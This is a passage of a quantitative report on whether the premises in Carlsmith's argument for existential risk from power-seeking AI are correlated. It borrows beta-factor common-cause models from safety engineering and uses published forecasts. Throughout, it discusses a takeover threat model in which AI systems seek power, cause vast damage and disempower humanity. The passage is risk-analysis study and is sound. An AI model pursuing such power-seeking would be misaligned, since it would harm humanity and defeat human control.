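The total rises from 5.1% to 8.6%, a factor of 1.7 (own calculation). The single draw applies only one time in ten but accounts for nearly half of the total, because the whole chain then comes true 40% of the time, compared with 5% when the premises are independent.

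The next table applies the same steps to chains whose premises all have the same probability, with the uplift in brackets (own calculation).

| Chain | Independent product | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five premises at 50% | 3.1% | 7.8% (2.5) | 12.5% (4.0) |
| Six premises at 50% | 1.6% | 6.4% (4.1) | 11.3% (7.2) |
| Five premises at 80% | 32.8% | 37.5% (1.14) | 42.2% (1.29) |
| Five premises at 90% | 59.0% | 62.1% (1.05) | 65.2% (1.10) |

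Bentham's Bulldog used all three five-premise chains as illustrations in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. The commenter who complained about correlated mistakes was objecting to the chain with 90% on each premise, where dependence matters least. Setting β = 0.2 raises that chain's overall probability only from 59% to 65%. The complaint has much more force against the footnote about someone who puts 50% on every step, because the same β raises the overall probability from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8.

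The two published chains fall between these extremes (own calculation).

| Chain | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | 5.1% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 12.1% | 15.6% |
| Bentham's Bulldog's five stages | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.8% |

A β of 0.2 more than doubles both totals, but this correction is still small compared with Carlsmith's range of roughly 1% to 40%.

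The result also depends on the form of the mixture. Under copying, where each premise separately follows a shared state with probability β, five premises at 50% give only 3.4% for β = 0.1 and 4.4% for β = 0.2. Copying would need a β of about 0.37 to match the 7.8% that the joint draw gives at 0.1. Copying extends to unequal premises if each premise uses a shared random number with probability β and its own random number otherwise. Carlsmith's total is then 5.4% at β = 0.1, almost the same as his original figure, and 6.2% at β = 0.2 (own calculation).

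### When β matters

Dividing the joint-draw formula by the independent product gives the uplift directly:

uplift = 1 + β × (largest uplift − 1)

largest uplift = (smallest p) / (independent product)

The uplift is largest at β = 1. No form of dependence can produce a larger one, since the premises cannot all be true more often than the least likely of them is. For n premises with the same probability p, the largest uplift is (1/p)ⁿ⁻¹, so for five premises at 50% it is 2⁴ = 16.

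An analyst can calculate this ratio before choosing β. If the ratio is close to 1, the choice hardly matters. The table also gives the β that doubles each total (own calculation).

| Chain | Largest uplift | β that doubles the total |
|---|---|---|
| Six premises at 50% | 32 | 0.03 |
| Five premises at 50% | 16 | 0.07 |
| Bentham's Bulldog's five stages | 11.6 | 0.09 |
| Carlsmith's six premises | 7.8 | 0.15 |
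| Carlsmith's three-premise version | 4.4 | 0.29 |
| Five premises at 80% | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| Five premises at 90% | 1.5 | none |

The uplift grows with the number of uncertain premises. Adding a premise at 50% to a chain of others at 50% doubles the maximum uplift, whereas adding Carlsmith's premise 6, at 95%, multiplies it by only 1.05.

Shared causes have a large effect on a low total when it comes from multiplying several middling probabilities, but not when it comes from one unlikely premise. Suppose four premises are at 90% and the fifth is at 5%. If they are independent, their product is 3.3%, about the same as for five premises at 50%. With β = 0.1, the total rises to only 3.5%, compared with 7.8% for the five premises at 50% (own calculation). The unlikely premise keeps the total low however strongly the others are correlated.

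Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued that trying to look reasonably uncertain about every step pushes a six-premise argument towards 1 in 64 and a three-premise argument towards 1 in 8. A shared draw reduces the ratio between these totals. With every premise at 50%, the ratio is 8 if the premises are independent. It falls to 2.5 with β = 0.1, where the totals are 16.3% for three premises and 6.4% for six, and to 1.8 with β = 0.2, where they are 20% and 11.3% (own calculation).

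The joint draw can also raise the total too much. The total never falls below β times the smallest probability, however many premises the author adds. Ten independent premises at 50% would all be true about 0.1% of the time, but with β = 0.1 the model gives 5.1% (own calculation). The pump model has the same fault, since adding pumps beyond the second barely reduces the risk it predicts. It is hard to believe that a single draw settles every step in a chain of ten or twenty.

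### The same β on a different version of the argument

The effect of β depends on how the author divides the argument. Carlsmith's shorter version (65%, 35% and 20%) gives almost the same product as the long one when the premises are treated as independent. With β = 0.1, the short version gives 6.1% and the long version 8.6%. With β = 1, they give 20% and 40% (own calculation). The results differ because the last premise of the short version covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. Any dependence between those steps should already be in its 20%, so β only needs to represent the links between the three premises. An analyst therefore can't use a β chosen for one version in the other.

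Merging premises by multiplication is riskier. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms proposed replacing the blogger's stages 2 and 3 with a single stage that has a 9% chance of failure. Applying β = 0.1 to the merged chain gives a total of 3.2%, whereas applying it to the original five stages gives 5.3% (own calculation). The 9% already assumes that the two stages fail independently, and applying β afterwards cannot restore the link between them. These two stages are the most likely to fail together, so an analyst should apply β before merging them or estimate the merged stage afresh.

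It also matters which premises the single draw covers. The shared conditions in Carlsmith's argument mostly affect premises 3 to 5. If the draw settles only those three, and premises 1, 2 and 6 are independent, then

P(all true) = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 × [β × 0.40 + (1 − β) × (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40)]

This gives 6.6% for β = 0.1 and 8.1% for β = 0.2, compared with 8.6% and 12.1% when the draw covers the whole chain (own calculation). The lower figures are more reasonable for a shared condition such as the difficulty of alignment.

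### The most that dependence can explain

Soares put the probability of catastrophe above 77%, about fifteen times Carlsmith's figure. Dependence between the premises can't account for the whole gap, so Carlsmith's multiplication can't be the only reason for it.

If a single draw always settled Carlsmith's chain, the total would be 40%. A total of 77% would require every premise to have an unconditional probability of at least 77%, and four of his six are lower. Reading his percentages as conditional raises the limit only to 65%. Premise 1 has no earlier premise to condition on, so its 65% stands even if he updated so badly that premises 2 to 6 are in fact all certain once premise 1 is true.

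Still, part of the disagreement is about dependence. Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If so, premise 5 would nearly always hold when premise 4 does. Carlsmith replied that he was somewhat sympathetic to this and had been considering revising premise 5 to reflect a stronger correlation. But even if premise 5 were certain given premise 4, the product of his probabilities would rise only from 5.1% to 12.8% (own calculation).

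The rest of the gap comes from the probabilities given to the premises. Soares's 77% is the product of 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-premise version. He also gave quick estimates for the six premises of 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Each is higher than Carlsmith's, and those for premises 3 and 5 are more than twice as high. He expects developers to run out of time to solve alignment and governments to waste any warnings they get. Anyone choosing between 5% and 77% has to decide whether he is right about that, which can't be determined by choosing a value of β.

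With β = 0.1, the correction barely changes Soares's three-premise total, raising it from 76.7% to 77.5% (own calculation). Shared causes matter most for people with middling credences, because someone who is nearly sure of every premise has little room for an increase.

### When the first two premises are nearly settled

Carlsmith made his 65% forecast for premise 1 in 2021 and encouraged readers with different forecasts to substitute their own. He also noted that his total would be higher if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems get built. By late 2026, readers have good reason to make that substitution.

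Much of the recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it unusually deep access. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. These figures were the largest single influence on *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI Futures Project forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. All of the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks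 will arrive before 2028.

A system like that would almost certainly meet the conditions of premise 1. Scientific research is one of Carlsmith's examples of a task that confers power, and it is hard to see how AI could run a research programme without making plans or understanding the world it works in. The premise's deadline is 2070, so even if the 2027 forecast were thirty years too early, premise 1 would still come true more than a decade before the deadline.

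The November forecasts also share a possible cause of error, because both rely on the METR report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes, largely from that report, that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If METR misread it, both forecasts are inaccurate. Such an error would matter a great deal for the choice between 2027 and 2032, but very little for a 2070 deadline. The forecasters were also moving toward earlier dates before the report came out. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of them moved his median date for the automation of software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028.

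Premise 2 is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith's 20% doubt came mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness would not be very useful, so that collections of specialised systems would do most of the work. Companies are already automating AI research, which is a long, open-ended task. They are also competing. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it values a lead highly.

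The table raises the first two premises and leaves the other four at Carlsmith's figures (own calculation).

| Premises 1 and 2 | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 80%, as in 2021 | 5.1% | 8.6% | 12.1% | 15.6% |
| 95% each | 8.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| 100% each | 9.9% | 12.9% | 15.9% | 18.9% |

Treating both premises as certain nearly doubles the independent product, a bigger change than setting β to 0.1 made to the original chain. Using 95% instead of 100% for them makes little difference.

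At β = 0.1, the uplift falls from 1.7 to 1.3. The shared part stays at 4% because the smallest probability is still 40%, while the independent part almost doubles. The correction shrinks only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.0 percentage points. The blogger's chain changes less because his first stage was already 90%. Setting it to 100% raises his total at β = 0.1 from 5.3% to 5.6% and lowers the uplift only from 2.1 to 1.9 (own calculation).

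With the first two premises settled, it also matters much less which premises the draw covers. With β = 0.1, a draw over premises 3 to 5 now gives 12.7%, and a draw over the whole chain gives 12.9%. In 2021 the corresponding figures were 6.6% and 8.6% (own calculation).

The 12.9% assumes that the later premises keep their old probabilities after the first two come true. If a shared cause really links all six, they should not. Under the joint draw with β = 0.1, the first two premises are both true 65% of the time when one draw settles everything and 52% of the time otherwise. Learning that they are true therefore raises the probability of a single draw from 10% to 12.2%. It also shows that the draw, if there was one, fell below 0.65, so the chance that it fell below 0.40 as well is 0.40/0.65, or 62%. The probability of the whole chain becomes

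0.122 × 0.615 + 0.878 × 0.0988 = 0.162

or 16.2% (own calculation). The 12.9% is right for someone who has looked at premises 3 to 6 again in 2026 and still gives them Carlsmith's percentages as unconditional probabilities. The 16.2% is right for someone who held all six percentages in 2021, believed in the single draw, and has learned nothing since except that premises 1 and 2 are true. If the later percentages are conditional, as Carlsmith intended, the answer is 9.9% and β plays no part.

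Rapid progress has nearly settled premise 1, and it is a shared condition that also bears on premises 3 to 5. An analyst who updates the first two premises on this evidence should also re-estimate those three before applying any β.

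## Estimating the shared fraction from published forecasts

Several groups have put probabilities on Carlsmith's premises, and their disagreements allow a rough estimate of β in the absence of failure logs for premises about AI. If the people who think alignment is hard also tend to think that disasters are hard to contain, those two premises are not independent for a reader who doesn't know whom to believe.

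We can measure how people's answers to different premises vary together by comparing two numbers. The first is the average total, found by multiplying each person's probabilities for the premises and averaging the results across people. The second is the product of the averages, found by averaging each premise's probability across people and multiplying those averages. Suppose Ann gives 90% to each of two premises and Ben gives 10% to each. Their totals are 81% and 1%, so the average total is 41%. Both premises average 50%, so the product of the averages is 25%. If Ann had instead given 90% and 10%, and Ben 10% and 90%, the product of the averages would still be 25%, but the average total would be 9%. The average total is higher than the product of the averages when people who give one premise a high probability tend to give the other a high probability too, and lower when they tend to give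 the other a low one.

Solving the joint-draw formula for β turns the gap into a shared fraction:

β = (average total − product of average premises) / (smallest average premise − product of average premises)

For the first version of Ann and Ben, β is (0.41 − 0.25) / (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.64 (own calculation).

The β calculated here measures how much probability is lost when someone averages a group's answers for each premise and then multiplies the averages. It does not correct any one person's total, because the people surveyed below mostly gave conditional probabilities.

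### Ten sets of answers to Carlsmith's premises

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen readers to review Carlsmith's report and published their probabilities in a table. Nine gave a number for all six premises, and Carlsmith's own figures make a tenth complete row. Of the other three, Soares merged several premises and two left one blank. The product column and the averages were calculated for this report. All figures are percentages.

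| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 43.5 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11.4 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
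| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| **Average** | 62.2 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 84.9 | 10.6 | 12.7 |

The ten totals average 10.6%, while the six average premises multiply to 5.6%. That is an uplift of 1.9. The smallest average premise is 51.0%, so

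β = (0.106 − 0.056) / (0.510 − 0.056) = 0.11

Kokotajlo and Lifland supply 70% of the average total between them, so the result depends heavily on who happened to be asked (own calculation).

| Rows used | Average total | Product of averages | Uplift | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10.6% | 5.6% | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| Without Kokotajlo | 6.9% | 4.2% | 1.7 | 0.06 |
| Without Kokotajlo and Lifland | 4.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 0.02 |
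| Without the anonymous engineer | 11.5% | 5.2% | 2.2 | 0.15 |

Dropping any one person leaves β between 0.06 and 0.15. The engineer's row has the opposite effect to Kokotajlo's because the engineer gave both very high and very low answers, with 90% on premise 5 and 10% on premise 4.

Kokotajlo is also the only person in the table whose stated total (65%) is far from the product of his premise probabilities (43.5%). He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy in his review. He may have thought his own conditional probabilities were too low, or he may have been counting catastrophes that don't pass through all six premises. The other nine stated totals are so close to the products that most of these reviewers probably just multiplied.

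### Whose picture of the world is right

Averaging the totals makes sense for a reader who thinks one of the ten reviewers has roughly the right picture of the world but doesn't know which one. The shared condition is then which reviewer's picture is right, and it has ten states instead of two, each with a starting weight of 10%.

The reviewers start with equal weights, but these should change as premises come true. If APS systems become feasible, that is evidence for the reviewers who expected it, so weight shifts from Aschenbrenner, who said 25%, towards the engineer, who said 90%. Once premises 1 to 4 have all come true, Kokotajlo and Lifland together hold 54% of the weight, up from 20%, while Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Thorstad together hold about 4%, down from 30% (own calculation). The estimate for premise 5 should therefore depend mostly on the more worried reviewers' forecasts.

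| Premise | Equal weights | Weighted by the earlier premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 62% | 62% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 69% | 66% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 51% | 59% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 58% | 66% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 52% | 71% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 85% | 94% |
| **Product** | **5.6%** | **10.6%** |

Multiplying the middle column resets the weights to equal at every premise, as if the outcomes so far were no evidence about who was right. Multiplying the last column gives the exact average total without β. Anyone who has the individual answers can therefore average the totals and skip the shared fraction. β is needed only when a survey publishes averages without the individual answers.

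Premise 2 goes down slightly in the last column. Reviewers who were confident that APS systems would be feasible tended to be less confident about the incentives to build them.

One analyst of the reviews converted the answers to log-odds, which spread out probabilities close to 0 and 1, and correlated every pair of premises across reviewers. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If the signs had been independent coin tosses, the probability of 13 or more positives would have been 0.4%. But the analyst warned readers to give this almost no weight. The correlations are not independent, because they come from the same few people, and the analyst admitted that they might have left the result out of the post if it had pointed the other way. The analysis also included Soares by splitting each of his merged answers into equal parts, which makes his answers agree with each other by construction.

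In the ten complete rows, using plain probabilities, 12 of the 15 correlations between premises are positive. The strongest is 0.91, between premise 3 (alignment is much harder) and premise 5 (humanity loses power). It is still 0.87 without Thorstad, who gave very low answers to both (own calculation). We would expect roughly this pattern if the reviewers disagreed mainly about how hard alignment is.

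A correlation of 0.91 between opinions implies a much weaker correlation between the premises themselves. Most of the reviewers gave middling probabilities, and if a picture gives premise 5 a 50% chance, learning that the picture is right doesn't settle whether premise 5 is true. If the ten pictures are equally likely and premises 3 and 5 are independent within each, the correlation between them is about 0.28 (own calculation).

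### A survey that mixed the answers

The largest debate over whether the steps in Carlsmith's chain are independent began with an essay that assumed they are. In 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. Bates entered *Dissolving AI Risk*, which surveyed 42 readers of three online communities that discuss the subject, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. The questions followed Carlsmith's, except that they assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be invented and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse.

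Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the number of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer to step 1, another's to step 2 and so on, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. The results show how widely the risk might vary given the community's uncertainty about each step. More than half of the simulated risks were below 3%, which was the essay's main point. The geometric mean of all 5,000, which Bates used as the headline figure, was 1.6%.

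Picking each answer from a different person removes any correlation between one person's answers. A commenter suggested multiplying each respondent's own answers instead to see how much this mattered, and Bates did so.

| | Answers mixed across people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The mean almost doubles, by a factor of 1.8. This is close to the 1.9 from Carlsmith's reviewers.

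The geometric mean is a poor test of dependence. The geometric mean of 42 totals is the 42nd root of their product, and that product is the same no matter which respondent gave which answer. Mixing the answers would therefore not change the geometric mean of the probabilities, however strongly the answers were linked. Bates averaged odds instead of probabilities, and some respondents skipped questions, which is presumably why the figure moved as much as it did.

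Calculating β also requires the ordinary mean of the answers for each step. The essay's averages for the steps are geometric means of odds too, and answers close to 100% pull them up. They are 97.2% for incentives, 72.8% for alignment difficulty, 62.5% for no deliberate misuse, 85.1% for exposure to high-impact inputs, 57.0% for disempowerment and 87.2% for existential catastrophe. Their product is 18.7%, which can't be compared with the 17.3% to show that the answers were not linked at all. When another commenter asked for the ordinary means, Bates reported that their product was 9.7%, without listing them.

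The only value still missing from the formula is the smallest of the six means. The lowest published average is 57%, and the ordinary mean for that step is probably somewhat lower. A mean of 57% gives a β of 0.16, and a mean of 50% gives 0.19. β cannot be below 0.13, because the six means multiply to 9.7%, so the smallest can be at most 68% (own calculation).

### The argument over independence

Bates had already conceded in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". The strongest challenge came in a comment that imagined two forecasters. Aida gives 10% to each of six stages, so her total is one in a million. Bjorn gives 99% to each, so his total is 94%. If either might be right, averaging their totals gives 47%. Mixing their answers stage by stage gives only 2.6% (own calculation), because it assumes that Bjorn could easily be right about three stages and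 Aida about the other three. The commenter thought alignment researchers do differ in this way, with some more optimistic than others at every stage, and added that anyone who finds Bjorn wrong about the first stage should trust him less on the rest.

Bates gave several reasons for keeping the assumption:

- Nobody had made a strong theoretical case that particular steps in Carlsmith's chain are correlated.
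- In the survey there were more correlations than chance would produce, but most of them involved the step about alignment difficulty.
- Merging steps that seemed redundant left the geometric mean almost unchanged.
- The uncertainty in the subject spans orders of magnitude, so an error of about half in a point estimate is not fatal.

The commenter who had invented Aida and Bjorn found the correlations reassuringly small. That reassurance seems premature, because modest correlations between pairs can add up over six steps, and the check that kept each person's answers together raised the mean by 80%. The merging test offers little reassurance either, because it tracked the geometric mean, which hardly responds to dependence, and the merged steps still used answers from different people. The last reason is fair for judging whether the risk is nearer 1% or 100%, but it doesn't help someone choosing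 between 9.6% and 17.3%.

Part of the argument was about which average to use. Suppose someone must win two coin tosses. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance of winning is therefore 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth taking at 25%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%, and at 9% the bet is not worth taking (own calculation, from a commenter's example). For a decision that depends on the probability of catastrophe, the ordinary mean is the right summary, and it is the one that dependence affects. Bates replied that people should look at the whole distribution and stop arguing about summaries, which is reasonable, but that distribution was also produced by mixing.

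### Superforecasters on the same premises

The company Good Judgment employs superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. In 2022 and 2023 it had 21 of them review Carlsmith's report. They worked alone at first, then discussed the questions as a team with other superforecasters. The group's median answers in May 2023 were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40% for the six premises, and 1% for all six together. Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the six medians multiply to only about 0.2%.

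Treating 1% as the true total gives a β of 0.17 (own calculation). But medians don't multiply as means do, even when the premises are independent, so some or all of the gap may not come from dependence. The gap even ran in the opposite direction in the earlier, solitary round, where the medians multiply to 0.9% but the median total was 0.3%.

The individual answers from that round are public, and 20 of the forecasters gave a number for every premise. Their totals average 1.5%, and their average premises multiply to 0.9%. The uplift is 1.7, similar to that of the other two groups, but β is only 0.03 because full dependence would multiply the total by 20, given the group's average of 18% for premise 5. More than half of the average total comes from one forecaster, whose premises multiply to 16%. Without that forecaster, the average total and the product of the average premises are both 0.7%,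 and β is practically zero (own calculation).

The correlation between answers on premises 3 and 5 is weak in this group too. It is 0.17 among the 20 superforecasters (own calculation), compared with 0.91 among the ten reviewers. If the difficulty of alignment does affect both premises, then either most of the superforecasters missed this or they allowed for it in their conditional probabilities, and the strong correlation among the reviewers comes partly from who they were.

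Good Judgment also asked whether each forecaster's direct estimate for the whole chain differed from the product of their premises, mentioning the multiple-stage fallacy by name. A large difference might reflect dependence that the forecaster sensed but left out of the separate premise estimates. Some differences are too large for dependence to explain. One forecaster gave 15% for the whole chain, but their premises multiply to 0.4%, with 10% on the last one. A chain can't be more likely than any of its conditional premises, so that forecaster must have been answering a different question or not have reconciled the two answers. Another forecaster gave 5% for the whole chain, with premises that multiply to less than 0.01%.

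### Links in the world or links between people

One commenter on Bates's survey pointed out the central difficulty. Mixing people's answers is right if they are correlated because of errors in reasoning and wrong if the correlation comes from how the world is, but the numbers look the same in both cases.

General worry about AI could make people's answers correlate even if the events they are forecasting are not linked. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychology research, surveyed people on 16 concerns about AI. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. A person who is anxious about AI in general might give higher probabilities to all six of Carlsmith's premises, and the formula would turn that into a positive β. The reviewers' answers don't fit this explanation especially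 well, because general worry should raise the answers to every premise, and their answers to premise 1 were negatively correlated with those to premises 2 and 4. But ten reviewers are too few to rule it out.

Forecasts can also correlate because forecasters have read the same arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI. They fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought future systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch them off and that the risks are overstated. These beliefs correspond loosely to Carlsmith's premises, so the clusters look like evidence of a shared condition. However, the least worried people were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research,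 and only 21% of the sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give a system a reason to seek power. Some of the clustering may therefore reflect whether people have encountered a particular set of arguments. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from around 50% to around 70%. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised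 theirs. The audience had chosen to attend, and the poll asked only about the overall risk, not about individual premises. But if such a talk raised newcomers' answers on every premise at once, the premises would appear more closely linked than before in a survey that mixed those newcomers with people who had not attended, even though nothing about AI had changed.

Persuasion is still relevant, because if the talk's argument is correct, the people it persuaded have learned about a real shared condition, and their answers should move together. The survey can't establish whether the argument is sound, so it can't settle whether to count that movement as dependence or as an echo.

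A direct test would be to let people learn whether the supposed condition holds and see whether their disagreement shrinks. The closest attempt is *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptical and concerned forecasters whose estimates of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart. Neither side moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to close the gap by about one point. So if one condition does lie behind the disagreement, the forecasters could not find a way to observe it in the next few years. This result is about equally consistent with a disagreement over a deep fact about alignment that only much more capable systems would reveal and with a difference in temperament.

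Disagreement over premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, poses a separate problem. Carlsmith regards this as largely a matter of ethics, and two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about it. The superforecasters' answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. When people's values happen to correlate with their forecasts for the other premises, the formula counts that correlation as dependence between premises.

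Newer surveys don't yet give a better estimate. Field asked people how much they agreed with statements. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* does collect experts' probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030, but for separate types of risk, such as weaponisation and competitive dynamics. These may occur together, so multiplying their probabilities would not give the probability of the catastrophe that a single argument describes.

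The method can also miss real dependence. Suppose all ten reviewers were equally unsure how hard alignment is, and so all gave the same unconditional probabilities. The average total would then equal the product of the averages, and β would be zero, even if alignment difficulty strongly linked three of the premises. The method detects a shared condition only to the extent that reviewers disagree about it. The calculated β is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the dependence between the premises.

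These surveys support trying shared fractions from zero to about 0.2 when combining a group's published averages. They are weaker evidence for correcting a single author's chain of premises, because one unsure author may have far more uncertainty in common across the premises than ten confident reviewers who disagree.

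## Choosing a defensible shared fraction

An analyst who has only one author's percentages, and no survey to compare them with, still has to choose β. Engineers face the same problem with equipment that has no failure records. Rausand lists three ways to set β: expert judgement, checklists, and estimates from observed failures. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) found 20 versions of the model. Nine take β from failure records, nine from an assessment of the system's defences, and two combine methods. Companies usually start with a checklist and switch to another model once they have data. Nobody can make that switch for premises about AI, so the checklists are the more useful precedent.

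### Values for hardware

The best-known checklist is in Part 6 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), an international standard that engineers call IEC 61508. It has 37 yes-or-no questions under eight headings:

- physical separation
- diversity of technology, design and staff
- simplicity and experience with the design
- analysis of past failures
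- procedures
- training and safety culture
- control of the environment
- testing under environmental stress

Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into β. More points give a lower β. It ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that decide when to trip a safety system, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for equipment such as valves. An older method, by Humphreys, allowed values from 0.01% to 30%.

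Values from the field are higher. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities, looking for dangerous failures that stay hidden until someone tests the equipment or needs it. The last column is this report's own calculation from the study's counts.

| Equipment | β in the industry's 2013 handbook | β suggested from the review | Failures that belonged to shared events |
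|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown and blowdown valves | 5% | 12% | 24% |
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11% | 22% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% | 52% |
| Gas and fire detectors | 7% | 15% | 28% |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 15% | 29% |

All the suggested values are above the 10% that the standard allows for such equipment but well below the raw shares in the last column. Hauge and colleagues consider the raw shares too pessimistic because components that failed together did not always belong to the same safety system. For certain types of equipment, the number of shared failures ranged from none at some facilities to a great many at others. The industry has since used more operating experience to revise its figures again in PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021).

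Even with good records, the estimate of β depends on the method. Among 54 failed level transmitters, 13 had failed in three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two. Counting all 13 gives a β of 24%. Counting each event as if it had disabled only two transmitters gives 13%. A third method estimates how likely a second transmitter in a group is to fail if the first has failed. It gives 18% if the groups contain nine transmitters and 8% if they contain 18 (own calculation for groups of 18).

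Hauge and colleagues note that a real improvement, such as separating two components, may not change the checklist's β, because the total score has to rise a long way before the table gives a different value. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) criticises the standard for not explaining where the points for each question come from.

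They propose 70 questions under ten headings, and cap β at 10% if the organisation's safety culture is strong, 20% if it is moderate and 30% if it is poor. In their worked example, a system with a strong culture and mostly middling defences scores 56 out of 100 for susceptibility, so β is 56% of 10%, or 5.6%. With a poor culture, the same system would get 16.8% (own calculation), so the judgement about culture alone can triple β.

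### Why the numbers do not transfer

A β of 5% for valves describes rare failures in equipment that engineers tried to protect from shared failures by separating equipment and training staff. Nobody has designed the premises of an AI argument to be independent, so the low value for valves is no evidence for a low value here.

The same β also raises the total far less for premises of middling probability than for pumps that rarely fail. An engineer may reasonably treat the difference between a β of 1% and a β of 5% as urgent, but in a premise chain it is minor.

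Values for the shared fraction do not transfer well even between industries. In *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, Govardhan Rao (2026) found that most shared failures in past railway incidents came from operations, while the standard emphasises design. The thesis also describes the standard's estimates as often too cautious, the opposite of what the Norwegian data suggest. If railways and oil platforms need different values, it makes little sense to borrow either for a claim about whether governments will contain a misaligned AI.

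The practice of asking for concrete reasons why two things might fail together does transfer. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of it for software, where failure data are scarce. The method groups components by what they share, and one component can belong to several groups.

### A checklist for premises

The questions below adapt the standard's eight headings to a pair of premises. As in the standard, a "yes" points towards independence. The last column applies the questions to Carlsmith's premises that power-seeking AI systems cause more than $1 trillion of damage (premise 4) and that humanity then loses power (premise 5). The questions and answers are this report's suggestions, and no failure data support them.

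| Heading | Question | Premises 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Do the two premises depend on different facts? | No. Both depend on how hard alignment is. |
| Diversity | Would different safeguards have to fail? | Partly. Developers may reuse the same training methods, but governments can also ban systems. |
| Experience | Do we have a record of similar events for each premise? | No. |
| Analysis | Would the case for one premise survive a serious mistake in the case for the other? | Partly. Both cases assume that deployed systems seek power. |
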